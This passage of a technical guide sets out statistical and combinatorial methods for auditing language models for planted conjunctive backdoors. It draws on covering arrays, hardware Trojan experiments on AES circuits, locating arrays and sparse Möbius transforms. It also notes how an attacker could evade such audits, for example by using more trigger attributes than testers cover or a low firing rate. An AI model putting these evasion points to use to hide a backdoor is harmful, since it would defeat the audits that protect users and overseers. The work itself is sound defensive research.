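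Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 were described in enough detail to analyze. Testing every pair of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. For an early version of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing pairs was less successful on the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, where it exposed more than 80% of some kinds of flaw but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

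NIST has since found no failure that needs more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, while acknowledging that this cannot guarantee finding every defect. A test of web-browser standards shows how much the choice can matter. NIST already had 36,626 exhaustive tests, and Kuhn, Simos and Kacker replaced them with covering arrays:

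| Strength | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,818 | 72 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 72 |
| 6 | 4,227 | 72 |

Testing at strength 4 exposed all 72 known failures with 5% of the original tests. Strength 3 showed no improvement over strength 2, and a tester who stopped there would have missed 45 of the failures.

However, these studies are weak evidence about triggers that someone designed. Accidental faults probably need few conditions because programmers rarely write rules with many. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker counted the variables in 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software and found a distribution similar to that of faults in untested programs. An attacker can choose any number of conditions, so one who knows that testers stop at six can choose seven. Errors that researchers planted in the collision-avoidance module were harder to detect than real ones,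 and some needed strength 5, although nobody had designed them to escape this kind of test.

Each extra attribute in a trigger reduces the number of victims the attacker can reach. Most of the conjunctive backdoors that researchers have planted in language models need two attributes, but only because two was convenient for experiments. An auditor has to choose the covering array's strength based on the threat scenario and the budget, and should report it with the list of factors.

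### How the division into factors changes the guarantee

The auditor decides what counts as one factor, so "all pairs covered" means little without that list of factors. For example, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It changes each image in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors, with four strengths for each change. This gives 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations.

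If the altered image and the altered question are each one factor with 20 levels, covering all pairs takes all 400 combinations. Splitting each change into kind and strength gives four factors, and 25 runs then cover all pairs. Those 25 runs may miss a failure that needs one particular blur and one particular set of typing errors, because that failure is a combination of two levels in the first description but four in the second.

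Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions with four models, so they could check what smaller tests would have missed. They first selected the questions that a model answered correctly with no change and with every single change. For two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. They then compared several ways to choose 25 combinations:

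| Choice of 25 combinations | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays found more failures than random choice but fewer than trying the strongest changes first. These failures were accidental, and accidental failures tend to become more likely as an image gets blurrier. A planted trigger need not involve an extreme change, so this ranking may not hold for backdoors. The result is still a reason to use some tests on combinations that look dangerous and the rest on systematic coverage.

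The same problem arises in the code audit. Suppose the backdoor activates only when an electricity operator writes in formal Ukrainian. If "formal Ukrainian" is one level of the language factor, the trigger has order two and a strength-2 array will activate it. If language and formality are separate factors, the trigger has order three and the array may miss it. Splitting an attribute into separate factors therefore makes the array smaller but weakens its guarantee.

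### Planted Trojans in an encryption circuit

A hardware Trojan is a malicious addition to a circuit, inserted during a chip's design or manufacture. Like a backdoor in a language model, it has a trigger and a harmful effect. *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, 2016) tested whether covering arrays could set off Trojans in a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard.

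The AES circuit takes a 128-bit key, and a typical Trojan watched eight of those bits. When those bits matched a chosen pattern, such as 11100101, an extra logic gate reversed the signal that tells the circuit whether to encrypt or decrypt, and the output became nonsense. An attacker has about 366 trillion ways to choose eight bits and a pattern. The tester did not know which bits the Trojan watched, but could compare every output with that of a trusted version of the circuit.

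Each bit is a two-level factor, and the Trojan is a conjunctive trigger of order eight. Voyiatzis and colleagues used seven suites of test vectors, each a covering array for 128 bits. The last column below shows approximately how many random vectors are needed to bring the average number of missed patterns below one, calculated with the formula for random runs.

| Strength | Patterns to cover | Vectors in the suite | Random vectors needed |
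|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 37 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 | 111 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 294 |
| 5 | 8.5 billion | 252 | 720 |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 1,690 |
| 7 | 12 trillion | 2,462 | 3,840 |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | 8,570 |

The 11 vectors in the first suite are the fewest that can cover every pair of 128 bits. All the suites are tiny compared with the 2^128 possible keys.

Voyiatzis and colleagues confirmed this guarantee in simulations. They planted Trojans whose triggers depended on two to eight bits, and each one fired whenever the suite's strength was at least that number of bits. Although they describe 112 variants, their tables give results for 17 different eight-bit Trojans. All 17 fired under the suites of strength 6, 7 and 8, while 13 fired under the strength-4 suite and only 11 under the strength-5 suite.

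Voyiatzis and colleagues write that every Trojan that fired under a weaker suite also fired under the stronger ones. That is true of their tests with triggers of different lengths, but elsewhere in their results one eight-bit Trojan fired once each under strengths 2, 3 and 4 and never under strength 5. This can happen because none of those suites is guaranteed to contain any given eight-bit pattern, so whether one does is largely a matter of chance.

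The strength-6 suite's success also comes more from its size than from its structure. A random vector has a 1 in 256 chance of containing a given eight-bit pattern, so 720 random vectors would include it at least once with a probability of 94%. Firing all 17 Trojans with 720 vectors is therefore good but unsurprising.

### Counting the firings

In a balanced design with N runs, a trigger of order k fires N/2^k times. A covering array guarantees only that the trigger fires at least once, but the average over all possible patterns in the same k positions is still N/2^k. Each vector has exactly one pattern in any eight chosen positions, so the 256 possible patterns occur an average of 68.5 times each across the 17,544 vectors.

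Voyiatzis and colleagues also compared each suite with an equal number of random vectors. In this table, the strength of each suite equals the number of bits in the trigger:

| Trigger bits (k) | Vectors (N) | Expected firings, N/2^k | Covering suite | Random suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 37 | 4.6 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 112 | 7.0 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 252 | 7.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 720 | 11.3 | 21 | 11 |
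| 7 | 2,462 | 19.2 | 23 | 19 |
| 8 | 17,544 | 68.5 | 67 | 71 |

Most counts are close to expectation. The main exception is a trigger of eight ones, which fired between 159 and 272 times in the largest suite, depending on which bits it used. That is two to four times the average, so all-ones patterns are over-represented and some others must be under-represented. Seven other patterns in the same eight positions fired between 43 and 142 times. An attacker would do better to avoid a uniform pattern, but this suite still activates every eight-bit trigger at least once.

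Random vectors triggered these Trojans about as often as the covering arrays did, but they left some patterns untested. The 11 random vectors covered 94.92% of two-bit patterns and missed 1,649, while the 11 designed vectors missed none. A set of 37 random vectors missed 0.8% of three-bit patterns, and a set of 720 missed only about one six-bit pattern in 80,000. An attacker who happened to choose a missing pattern would escape detection, but this risk shrinks quickly as the number of vectors grows.

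At strength 8, the designed suite is larger than it needs to be. By the union bound, which adds up the chances of missing each pattern, 10,000 random vectors would have less than a 1% chance of missing any of the 366 trillion patterns. Random testing needs about three times as many vectors as the designed suite at strengths 2 to 5 and about half as many at strength 8, although Voyiatzis and colleagues say it needs enormously more for complete coverage. The designed suite is certain to cover every pattern, while a random suite's coverage would be hard to check because the researchers could not count the patterns covered beyond six bits.

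Results from software testing are similar. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker looked for configurations that make a simulated computer network seize up. An array of 752 tests found 14, compared with an average of 10 to 13 for random sets of the same size. With only 28 tests, the array found none and the random sets found fewer than one on average.

Covering arrays are therefore most useful when each run takes a lot of time or money and the strength is low, as in a prompt audit with a few dozen cells. Six random cells of the five-attribute grid would miss the example's backdoor 18% of the time, whereas the six-run array always triggers it. An auditor who already has a set of prompts can instead measure what share of the possible combinations it covers and add prompts for the rest. Qin, Cui and colleagues compared almost 300,000 test suites for eight open-source programs and found that this share predicted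 how many faults a suite detects.

### Differences between a chip and a language model

The math of covering arrays is the same for prompts as for keys, but the hardware experiment had three advantages that language model auditors lack.

Tests for hardware Trojans can compare a chip with a trusted reference. AES has one correct output for each key and message, so any difference between the chip's output and a software version's reveals a fault. A model asked to write a program for an electricity operator has no such reference, because more than one program could be correct. Comparing the suspect model with another model is only a partial substitute, because two clean models also produce different outputs.

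Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) point out in *COVERT* that most methods for detecting Trojans require a chip known to be clean, access to the design, or the ability to change it, and buyers of commercial processors have none of these. They used a language model to write test programs that set off rare events inside a processor, since an attacker is likely to build a trigger from such events. On two processors that stood in for commercial ones, the programs activated more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events. Even if a program activates a Trojan, the tester must still recognise its effect to detect it.

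The circuit was also deterministic. The same key and message always gave the same output, so the Trojan only had to fire once to be exposed. In the example audit, one insecure program doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a clean model writes some too. Wan and Wang had their models always choose the most likely next word, which should remove most randomness, but rerunning the failures of the two Qwen models still reproduced only about 90% of them. A covering array guarantees that each combination it covers is tested at least once, but an auditor has to repeat each run enough times to notice the trigger's effect.

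Finally, the circuit had a fixed list of inputs, the 128 bits of its key, and a test vector set each one to exactly 0 or 1. But nobody can list every attribute of a prompt. Each level of an attribute also covers many possible wordings, and the auditor has to assume that they all affect the trigger in the same way. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo make a similar assumption when they divide a continuous input into classes, and consider it reasonable if the classes are well chosen. With a backdoor, the attacker decides where the boundaries are, and the auditor may have drawn them elsewhere.

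A fixed list of inputs does not cover every Trojan either. Voyiatzis and colleagues left for later work Trojans that depend on earlier inputs and Trojans that leak information without changing the output. A Trojan that depends on earlier inputs resembles a backdoor that needs several messages in a certain order. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe arrays for testing order, in which every ordering of any three events occurs at least once. Six events have 720 possible orders, but ten tests are enough to cover every ordering of any three. An auditor could use such an array to choose the order of topics in a long conversation.

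## Working out which attributes form the trigger

A suspicious run gives the auditor a prompt that sets off the backdoor, but that prompt usually has more attributes than the trigger needs. The eight-run design left five possible explanations, and the six-run covering array left eleven possible conjunctions. A few extra runs, chosen after the first results, can identify the trigger. The auditor can also start with a larger design that identifies the combination in one round, or use algorithms that deliberately mix effects and then separate them by calculation.

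### Follow-up cells for the five explanations

The missing cells that matter most have exactly two of the attributes A (sector), B (language) and D (production use). The five explanations predict these rates:

| New cell | A and B | A and D | B and D | A, B and D | Separate influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, not D | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| A and D, not B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
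| B and D, not A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

No two columns are the same, so the three cells together separate all five explanations. Two cells would not be enough. For example, "B and D" and "A, B and D" both predict 20% in each of the first two cells. An auditor who tests the cells one at a time may be able to stop early. In the example, the first cell comes out at 60%, which only "A and B" predicts. If the separate influences add up in log-odds instead of percentage points, the last column becomes 38%, which is still far from 20% and 60%.

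The auditor also has to choose levels for C and E. Run 4 fired with both at −, so it makes sense to keep them there. Each new cell then differs from run 4 in a single attribute, so any drop in the rate must come from changing that attribute.

The new cells can also reveal a rule that is not on the list. For example, aliasing left open the possibility of an unusual backdoor that fires on foreign-language requests whenever C and E are at the same level. This backdoor would give 60%, 20% and 60% in the three cells, which matches none of the columns.

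### Fold-over

Sometimes the first results do not suggest a short list of explanations. The auditor can then run a fold-over, which repeats the whole design with every sign reversed. For the eight-run design, this adds the following runs:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | 60% |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | + | 20% |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | − | 20% |
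| 12 | − | − | + | − | + | 20% |
| 13 | + | + | − | − | + | 60% |
| 14 | − | + | − | + | − | 20% |
| 15 | + | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 16 | − | − | − | − | − | 20% |

In the first eight runs, D = AB, so the column for production use estimated D + AB, which was 20 points. In the new runs, D = −AB, so the same column estimates D − AB, which is −20 points. The average of the two estimates is the effect of production use, which is zero, and half their difference is the interaction between sector and language, which is 20 points. The new runs also include each of the three follow-up combinations twice.

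Because BCDE remains in the defining relation, the sixteen runs identify only 98 of the 242 possible triggers exactly, compared with 130 for the sixteen-run design with E = ABCD. An auditor who expects to need sixteen runs is therefore better off starting with the resolution V design. A second complete fold-over would repeat the same sixteen cells, while reversing E alone would add the other sixteen cells and complete the grid.

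If the provider updates the model between the two batches, the general rate of insecure code may shift. The combined data can't distinguish that shift from the ABD and ACE interactions, because all three have the same column. Rerunning one or two of the original cells with the second batch would reveal the shift.

### Dropping one attribute at a time from a prompt that fires

A one-at-a-time sweep works well once the auditor has a prompt that activates the backdoor, such as run 8, which has all five attributes. When the prompt contains a single conjunctive trigger, changing an attribute stops the backdoor if and only if that attribute is part of the trigger.

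This takes one run per factor, whatever the order of the trigger. It also handles triggers that need an attribute to be absent, because the auditor can change a − to a + and see whether the backdoor stops. Four more runs are enough to identify the trigger among the eleven conjunctions that the six-run covering array did not rule out. They start from that array's run 6, which has A, B, C and D at +, and change each of those four in turn.

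When there are many attributes, changing them in groups is quicker. Suppose a prompt with 128 attributes triggers a backdoor because of two of them, and the backdoor stops firing when the auditor resets all 128 to neutral levels. The auditor then resets only the first 64. If the backdoor stops firing, at least one of those 64 is needed; otherwise, none are. Repeated halving finds the first needed attribute in seven runs. A similar search among the remaining attributes finds the second, and the whole procedure takes at most 16 runs, including two checks for needed attributes not yet found. However, each run depends on the result of the one before, so an early misreading can send the search in the wrong direction.

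Drop-one testing can also fail if the prompt contains two complete triggers. Suppose "A and B" and "C and D" each fire the backdoor. Removing any single attribute from run 8 leaves one of the two triggers intact, so every attribute looks unnecessary. This is less likely if the starting prompt fires the backdoor with few unusual attributes.

When a factor has several levels, changing it to just one other level may not show whether it matters. If the backdoor responds to any Slavic language, for example, changing a Ukrainian request to Polish would not stop it, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that language is irrelevant. Removing an attribute can also change other parts of a prompt, such as its length or the requested program, so the auditor should keep the rest of the text as close to the original as possible.

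### Locating and detecting arrays

*Locating and Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (Colbourn and McClary, 2009) studies designs that identify the responsible combination from the pass/fail results of a single round of testing, without follow-up runs.

We write ρ(T) for the set of runs that contain a combination T. In the six-run covering array, "A and B", "A and D" and "B and D" all have the set {1, 6}, so the same two runs fail whichever of the three is the trigger. A locating array gives each combination a different set, so if only one combination is faulty, it is the one whose set matches the list of failed runs. A detecting array also ensures that no combination's set lies entirely inside another's.

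The ten-run covering array of strength 3 turns out to be both a locating and a detecting array for pairs:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − | − | − | 20% |
| 2 | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | − | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 4 | − | − | − | + | − | 20% |
| 5 | − | − | − | − | + | 20% |
| 6 | − | + | + | + | + | 20% |
| 7 | + | − | + | + | + | 20% |
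| 8 | + | + | − | + | + | 60% |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | + | 60% |
| 10 | + | + | + | + | − | 60% |

Here are the sets for a few of the 40 pairs:

| Combination | Runs that contain it |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8, 9, 10 |
| A and D | 7, 8, 10 |
| B and D | 6, 8, 10 |
| A and not D | 1, 9 |
| neither A nor D | 2, 3, 5 |

The backdoor fired in runs 8, 9 and 10, and "A and B" is the only pair that matches exactly those runs. These ten runs identify 70 of the 242 possible triggers exactly, as many as the twelve-run Plackett–Burman design.

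This works because the array has more strength than is needed to set off a two-attribute trigger. To distinguish "A and B" from "A and D", the auditor needs a run with A and B but without D. An array of strength 3 always contains this combination of three levels. Similarly, a covering array of strength t + 1 can locate any single trigger of order t or lower. However, the extra strength requires many more runs. For the Android phone settings, locating a faulty pair would take 137 runs instead of 29.

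Purpose-built locating and detecting arrays can be smaller than covering arrays of higher strength. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) describe a shopping application with three price levels, two kinds of shipping address, three shipping methods and four ways to pay, which give 72 combinations. Their covering array for pairs has 13 runs, their locating array 19 and their detecting array 24. A covering array of strength 3 would need at least 36 runs.

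### The assumed number of faulty combinations

These guarantees depend on a limit, d, on the number of faulty combinations. Colbourn and McClary label each array (d, t), where t is the number of factors in each combination. The ten-run array is a (1, 2)-array, so it assumes one faulty pair.

Suppose the model has two triggers, "A and B" and "C and D". Runs 6 to 10 would all fire. The same five runs would fire if the triggers were "A and C" and "B and D", so the auditor could not tell which two triggers were present. With a detecting array, the auditor can still tell that the assumption of only one faulty pair was wrong. The auditor crosses out every combination that occurs in a clean run. If there were one faulty pair, only that pair would remain, but here ten pairs remain. Jin and colleagues point out that, with a detecting array, a faulty combination is never crossed out, even when there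 are more faults than assumed.

Designing for more triggers soon takes many more runs or becomes impossible. *Consecutive Detecting Arrays for Interaction Faults* (Shi, Jiang and Tao, 2019) proves two limits that also apply to ordinary detecting arrays. When there are more than t factors with v levels each, the array needs at least (d + 1) × v^t runs, because every combination must occur in at least d + 1 of them. Also, d must be smaller than v, so two-level factors allow only one faulty combination.

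To see why the second limit holds, suppose the backdoor fires for foreign-language requests from both electricity operators and unnamed businesses. These two faulty pairs together cover every foreign-language request. The pair "foreign language and production use" would then never occur in a clean run, so no design could rule it out as a trigger. Adding a third customer type that gets normal code for foreign-language requests would solve this particular problem.

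Forbidden combinations can also make it impossible to locate the trigger. In Jin and colleagues' application, customers can pay by gift card only for domestic, same-day deliveries. "Gift card and domestic" and "gift card and same-day" therefore occur in the same valid tests, and no array can distinguish them. In an audit, this would matter less than ordinary aliasing, because no user could send a request containing one combination without the other.

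A single misjudged run is a bigger problem. If chance made run 9 of the ten-run array look clean, only runs 8 and 10 would seem to fire, which is the pattern for a trigger that needs A, B and D. In the sixteen-run resolution V design, the sets of firing runs for any two pairs differ in at least four runs, so an auditor who knows the trigger is a pair can correct one mistake. Seidel, Sarkar and colleagues (*Separating interaction effects using locating and detecting arrays*) and Colbourn and Syrotiuk (*Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors*, 2024) study interactions that affect a system's measured performance, which is closer to an auditor's situation than a simple pass or fail.

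### Locating Trojans in an encryption circuit

In *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits*, Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022) went beyond setting off a hardware Trojan to identifying its trigger. They planted Trojans in a circuit for AES encryption, as in the 2016 detection experiment. Their method uses only the test vectors and their pass or fail results. Under certain assumptions, it is guaranteed to locate every Trojan whose trigger does not depend on earlier inputs and is a pattern of at most a chosen number of input bits. In the experiments it located triggers of up to eight bits and compared well with randomised methods. The calculation that identifies the pattern takes negligible time.

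*Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses*, a poster by the same researchers, Simos, Kampel and Kitsos, covers both adaptive methods, which choose new tests after seeing results, and fixed designs like the arrays above. The fixed designs needed a competitive number of tests. Knowing the exact trigger pattern helps investigators work out what the attacker wanted.

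By the argument about extra strength, locating any two-bit Trojan with the suites from the 2016 experiment would take 37 vectors, compared with 11 for triggering it. For seven-bit Trojans, the number rises from 2,462 for triggering to 17,544 for locating. Shi and colleagues' limit means that a detecting array for eight-bit Trojans needs at least 512 vectors, though the real minimum is probably much higher.

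It is harder to judge whether a language model has passed a test. In *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, Kampel (2025) replaced words in 9,427 yes-or-no questions with synonyms, using covering arrays to include every pair of synonyms for different words. The question "can you drink alcohol in public in denmark", for example, became nine questions. An early LLaMA model answered 47.45% of the original questions correctly and 45.75% of the 90,976 questions in the arrays. When a model gets more than half of the unaltered questions wrong, an auditor can learn little from its failures on the altered ones about which synonyms cause errors. The pass or fail pattern is useful only if the model seldom fails without the combination the auditor is looking for.

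### The sparse Möbius transform

Some algorithms deliberately use aliasing, which is a nuisance in a small factorial design. The sparse Möbius transform, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2024, expresses a model's output as a sum of "and" terms in the 0/1 coding. The example has two non-zero terms, the baseline of 20 points and the 40-point term for A and B. The difficulty is finding them among the 32 possible terms, or among 2^n terms with n factors.

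The algorithm puts factors into groups and switches each group on or off as a unit. Suppose A and C form one group, B and E form another, and D stays at + throughout.

| A and C | B and E | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 20% |
| on | off | 20% |
| off | on | 20% |
| on | on | 60% |

The interaction contrast is again 40 points. It equals the sum of the 18 possible terms that include at least one factor from each group. The other three sums that can be calculated from these runs contain the remaining 14 terms. The algorithm can therefore determine which terms each sum contains, and if few terms are non-zero, many of the sums contain at most one non-zero term.

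To identify the term behind the 40-point contrast, the auditor repeats the four runs once for each factor, with that factor switched off throughout. The contrast falls to zero when either A or B is off and stays at 40 points when C, D or E is off, so the term must be "A and B". If switching off a factor leaves only part of the contrast, the sum contains more than one non-zero term.

The algorithm separates such mixed sums by repeating the process with different groups. Kang and colleagues show this for four terms in a sentiment model's response to a short film review. The first grouping isolated two terms and left the other two in the same sum. The second grouping isolated one of those two, and subtracting its value from the mixed sum, which Kang and colleagues call peeling, gave the other.

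The basic method needs far fewer samples than the full grid only when there are many factors. With six factors, it used 56 samples, compared with 64 for the full grid. In a simulation with 1,000 factors and 100 non-zero terms, it recovered every term from roughly 100,000 samples, about 10^−294 percent of all combinations.

### The sample bound and its assumptions

If every term involves at most t factors, the algorithm can switch off several factors at once to identify a term, much as in the halving search. It then needs O(Kt log n) samples, meaning at most an unspecified constant times Kt log n, where K is the number of non-zero terms.

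The proof assumes that the K terms are scattered at random among all possible terms of up to t factors and that every other term is exactly zero. K can grow only as a power of n, and t can grow no faster than about n^0.409. With noise, the proof also assumes that the non-zero terms have equal size and that each calculated sum has independent random error of the same typical size. Under these conditions, the chance of failure shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

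A single planted conjunction meets the two most important conditions, because it adds only one "and" term to the baseline and that term has few factors unless the attacker chose a high-order trigger. The attacker does not choose attributes at random, but the auditor can compensate by assigning factors to groups at random. Random grouping helps less with two or more triggers, because the attacker can still make the triggers share attributes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that important terms in real models are often related in this way.

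However, the guarantee is of little use for a single trigger, because with K = 2 a failure probability of order 1/K could have almost any value. This is a weakness of the proof more than of the method, since a single trigger rarely causes the collisions that make decoding difficult.

A trigger that needs an attribute to be absent adds terms to the formula. If the backdoor fires for A and B without D, the formula is 40 points for "A and B" minus 40 points for "A, B and D". The auditor can reduce this to a single term by starting from a prompt that fires the backdoor and calling each factor's level in that prompt "on".

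### SPEX and error-correcting codes

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the −1/+1 coding of factorial experiments instead. It starts with three randomly generated fractional factorial designs of 2^b runs each, in which every column is the sum of a known set of aliased effects.

SPEX then repeats each design with selected factors reversed, which changes the sign of every effect that includes an odd number of those factors. A fold-over reverses every factor. If one large effect dominates a column, its sign in each repetition shows whether the effect includes an odd or even number of the reversed factors. After enough repetitions, the pattern of signs identifies the effect. SPEX chooses the reversals using an error-correcting code, so it can still find the right effect when a few signs are wrong. Like the sparse Möbius transform, it subtracts each effect it finds and repeats the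 search.

For n factors, SPEX needs about 3 × 2^b × t × log n samples. With the paper's settings (b = 8 and t = 5), that is about 38,000 samples for 1,000 factors and more than 12,000 for ten. A full grid of ten two-level factors has only 1,024 cells, so SPEX is a poor choice for a short list of attributes, though an auditor could use it to find which words of a long prompt set off a backdoor.

Kang, Butler and their colleagues tested this on ordinary behaviour. In one example, GPT-4o mini was wrong 92.1% of the time on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. SPEX traced much of the error to a four-way interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". In a 128-sentence text, SPEX identified the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer a question.

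This coding dilutes a conjunctive trigger's effects. The dilution is manageable for a two- or three-attribute trigger, but an eight-attribute trigger would have 256 small coefficients. SPEX also relies on few effects being important, and can fail if many are.

### An adaptive version

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) returns to "and" terms, but its algorithm chooses each query based on the previous results. The algorithm switches off a group of factors and calculates how much of the output comes from terms that involve the group. It discards any set of terms whose sum is zero, splits the others again and subtracts each term as soon as it finds it. For a single trigger, this is much like the halving search.

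With s non-zero terms of at most d factors each, the algorithm needs O(sd log(n/d)) queries. Unlike the 2024 version, it does not assume that the terms are randomly placed, and the guarantee holds for any number of factors. Erginbas and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A second version needs more queries but runs many of them in parallel, which may suit an auditor who can send thousands of prompts at once.

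The main new assumption is that non-zero terms never cancel. The trigger that needs A and B without D violates this assumption if the auditor starts with all attributes at +. Its terms of +40 and −40 points add to zero, so switching off a group that contains A leaves the rate at 20%, and the algorithm would discard both terms. Starting from a prompt that fires the trigger avoids this problem when there is only one trigger, as it does for the 2024 version.

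### What random outputs break

All of these methods are easier to use when each query has an exact answer. The SPEX experiments measured a score calculated from the model's probabilities, so it had no sampling error. An auditor who counts insecure programs can only estimate each rate. With 100 outputs per cell and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

In the sparse Möbius transform, these errors build up. A sum for terms that involve two groups combines four rates, so its typical error is 8 points. With eight groups, it combines 256 rates and the typical error is 64 points, more than the lift of 40. The error therefore varies from sum to sum, contrary to the proof's assumption. Kang, Butler and their colleagues report that the transform fails in practice because of this amplification. SPEX averages the 256 rates, which reduces the typical error to 0.25 points. A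 two-attribute trigger with a 40-point lift would have coefficients of 10 points each, which would stand out.

Erginbas and colleagues leave the handling of noisy answers to future work. Their algorithm discards a set of terms when the terms sum to exactly zero, which rarely happens with estimated rates. The difference between two estimated rates has a typical error of almost 6 points, even when the true rates are equal. The auditor would therefore have to choose a threshold below which a difference counts as zero. If the algorithm then discarded the trigger by mistake, no later query would test for it.

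## Random outputs, repeats and sample size

A design can guarantee that one of its prompts contains the full trigger, but the auditor may still miss the backdoor because the model's outputs are random.

### Missing a backdoor that fires

Suppose the auditor collects r outputs from cells that contain the full trigger, and each one shows the planted behaviour with probability q. If the outputs are independent, all r of them look normal with probability (1 − q)^r. In a balanced design, only one output in 2^k comes from a cell that fires a trigger of order k, so the total number of outputs has to be larger:

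| q | Firings needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour | Total outputs, k = 2 | Total outputs, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 40% | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| 10% | 29 | 116 | 232 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,196 | 2,392 |

For small q, the number of firings needed is about 3/q. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same 299 for a harm that occurs in 1% of outputs. Software testers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) found that it typically took about 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a test was not flaky.

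Many planted backdoors have a high q. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), triggers made of several words worked on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports success rates above 80% with only 20 poisoned examples in 300,000. It also reports that backdoors become less reliable as sampling becomes more random. An attacker could choose a low q to avoid notice, but would then harm fewer victims.

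Because q depends on the sampling settings, the auditor should use the settings that users have. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. At temperature zero, a model that answers a true-or-false question with one token always gives its more likely answer, so an answer with a 40% probability never appears. A backdoor that works 40% of the time could go undetected for the same reason.

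### When clean outputs are also insecure

A single insecure program does not show that a model has a backdoor, because clean models often write insecure code too. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), ordinary models wrote vulnerable code at average rates of 8.5% to 37%, depending on the benchmark and which vulnerabilities counted. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used security-relevant tasks and found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of programs, depending on the tool.

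In the example, a program from the foreign-language electricity operator cell has a 60% chance of being insecure if the backdoor exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so an insecure program triples the odds that the backdoor exists. A secure program has probabilities of 40% and 80%, so it halves the odds. Programs from any other cell leave the odds unchanged because they are insecure 20% of the time either way. Kaur points out more generally that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to it. A prompt that elicits bad outputs from 90% of both doesn't help the auditor tell them apart.

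### The number of outputs needed to detect an effect

The auditor therefore has to compare rates. Suppose a balanced two-level design produces N outputs in total. For each factor, half of the outputs have it at + and half at −, and the estimated main effect is the difference between the two average rates. If p is the typical rate of insecure code, each average has a variance of p(1 − p)/(N/2). The variances of two independent averages add, so the standard error of the difference is

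2 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

By the usual convention, an effect is statistically significant if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Miller uses the same two numbers to plan comparisons between models. Setting the effect equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for N gives

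N ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/(effect)².

Averaging dilutes the effects of a conjunctive trigger to δ/2^(k−1), so the formula becomes

N ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/(δ/2^(k−1))².

With p = 20% and δ = 40 points, the results are:

| Order of trigger (k) | Size of each effect | Total outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 points | 126 |
| 3 | 10 points | 502 |
| 4 | 5 points | 2,009 |

Each extra attribute in the trigger halves the effects and so quadruples the number of outputs needed. The three totals are slightly too low because outputs vary more in the cells where the trigger fires. Pashley and Bind's variance formula for factorial effects averages over the cells, and using it raises the totals to about 141, 534 and 2,072.

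The total does not depend on the number of factors or cells, so the 126 outputs could be about 16 from each of eight cells or 8 from each of sixteen. However, 80% is the chance of detecting one particular effect. A two-attribute trigger produces three equal effects, and all three would be significant only about half the time.

### Comparing cells directly

Once the auditor knows which cell to suspect, the comparison takes far fewer outputs. The lift between a cell that fires the trigger and one that lacks a single required attribute is the full 40 points, whatever the order of the trigger. The same reasoning, applied to rates of 60% and 20%, gives

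(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.4² ≈ 20

outputs in each of the two cells, or 40 in total. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

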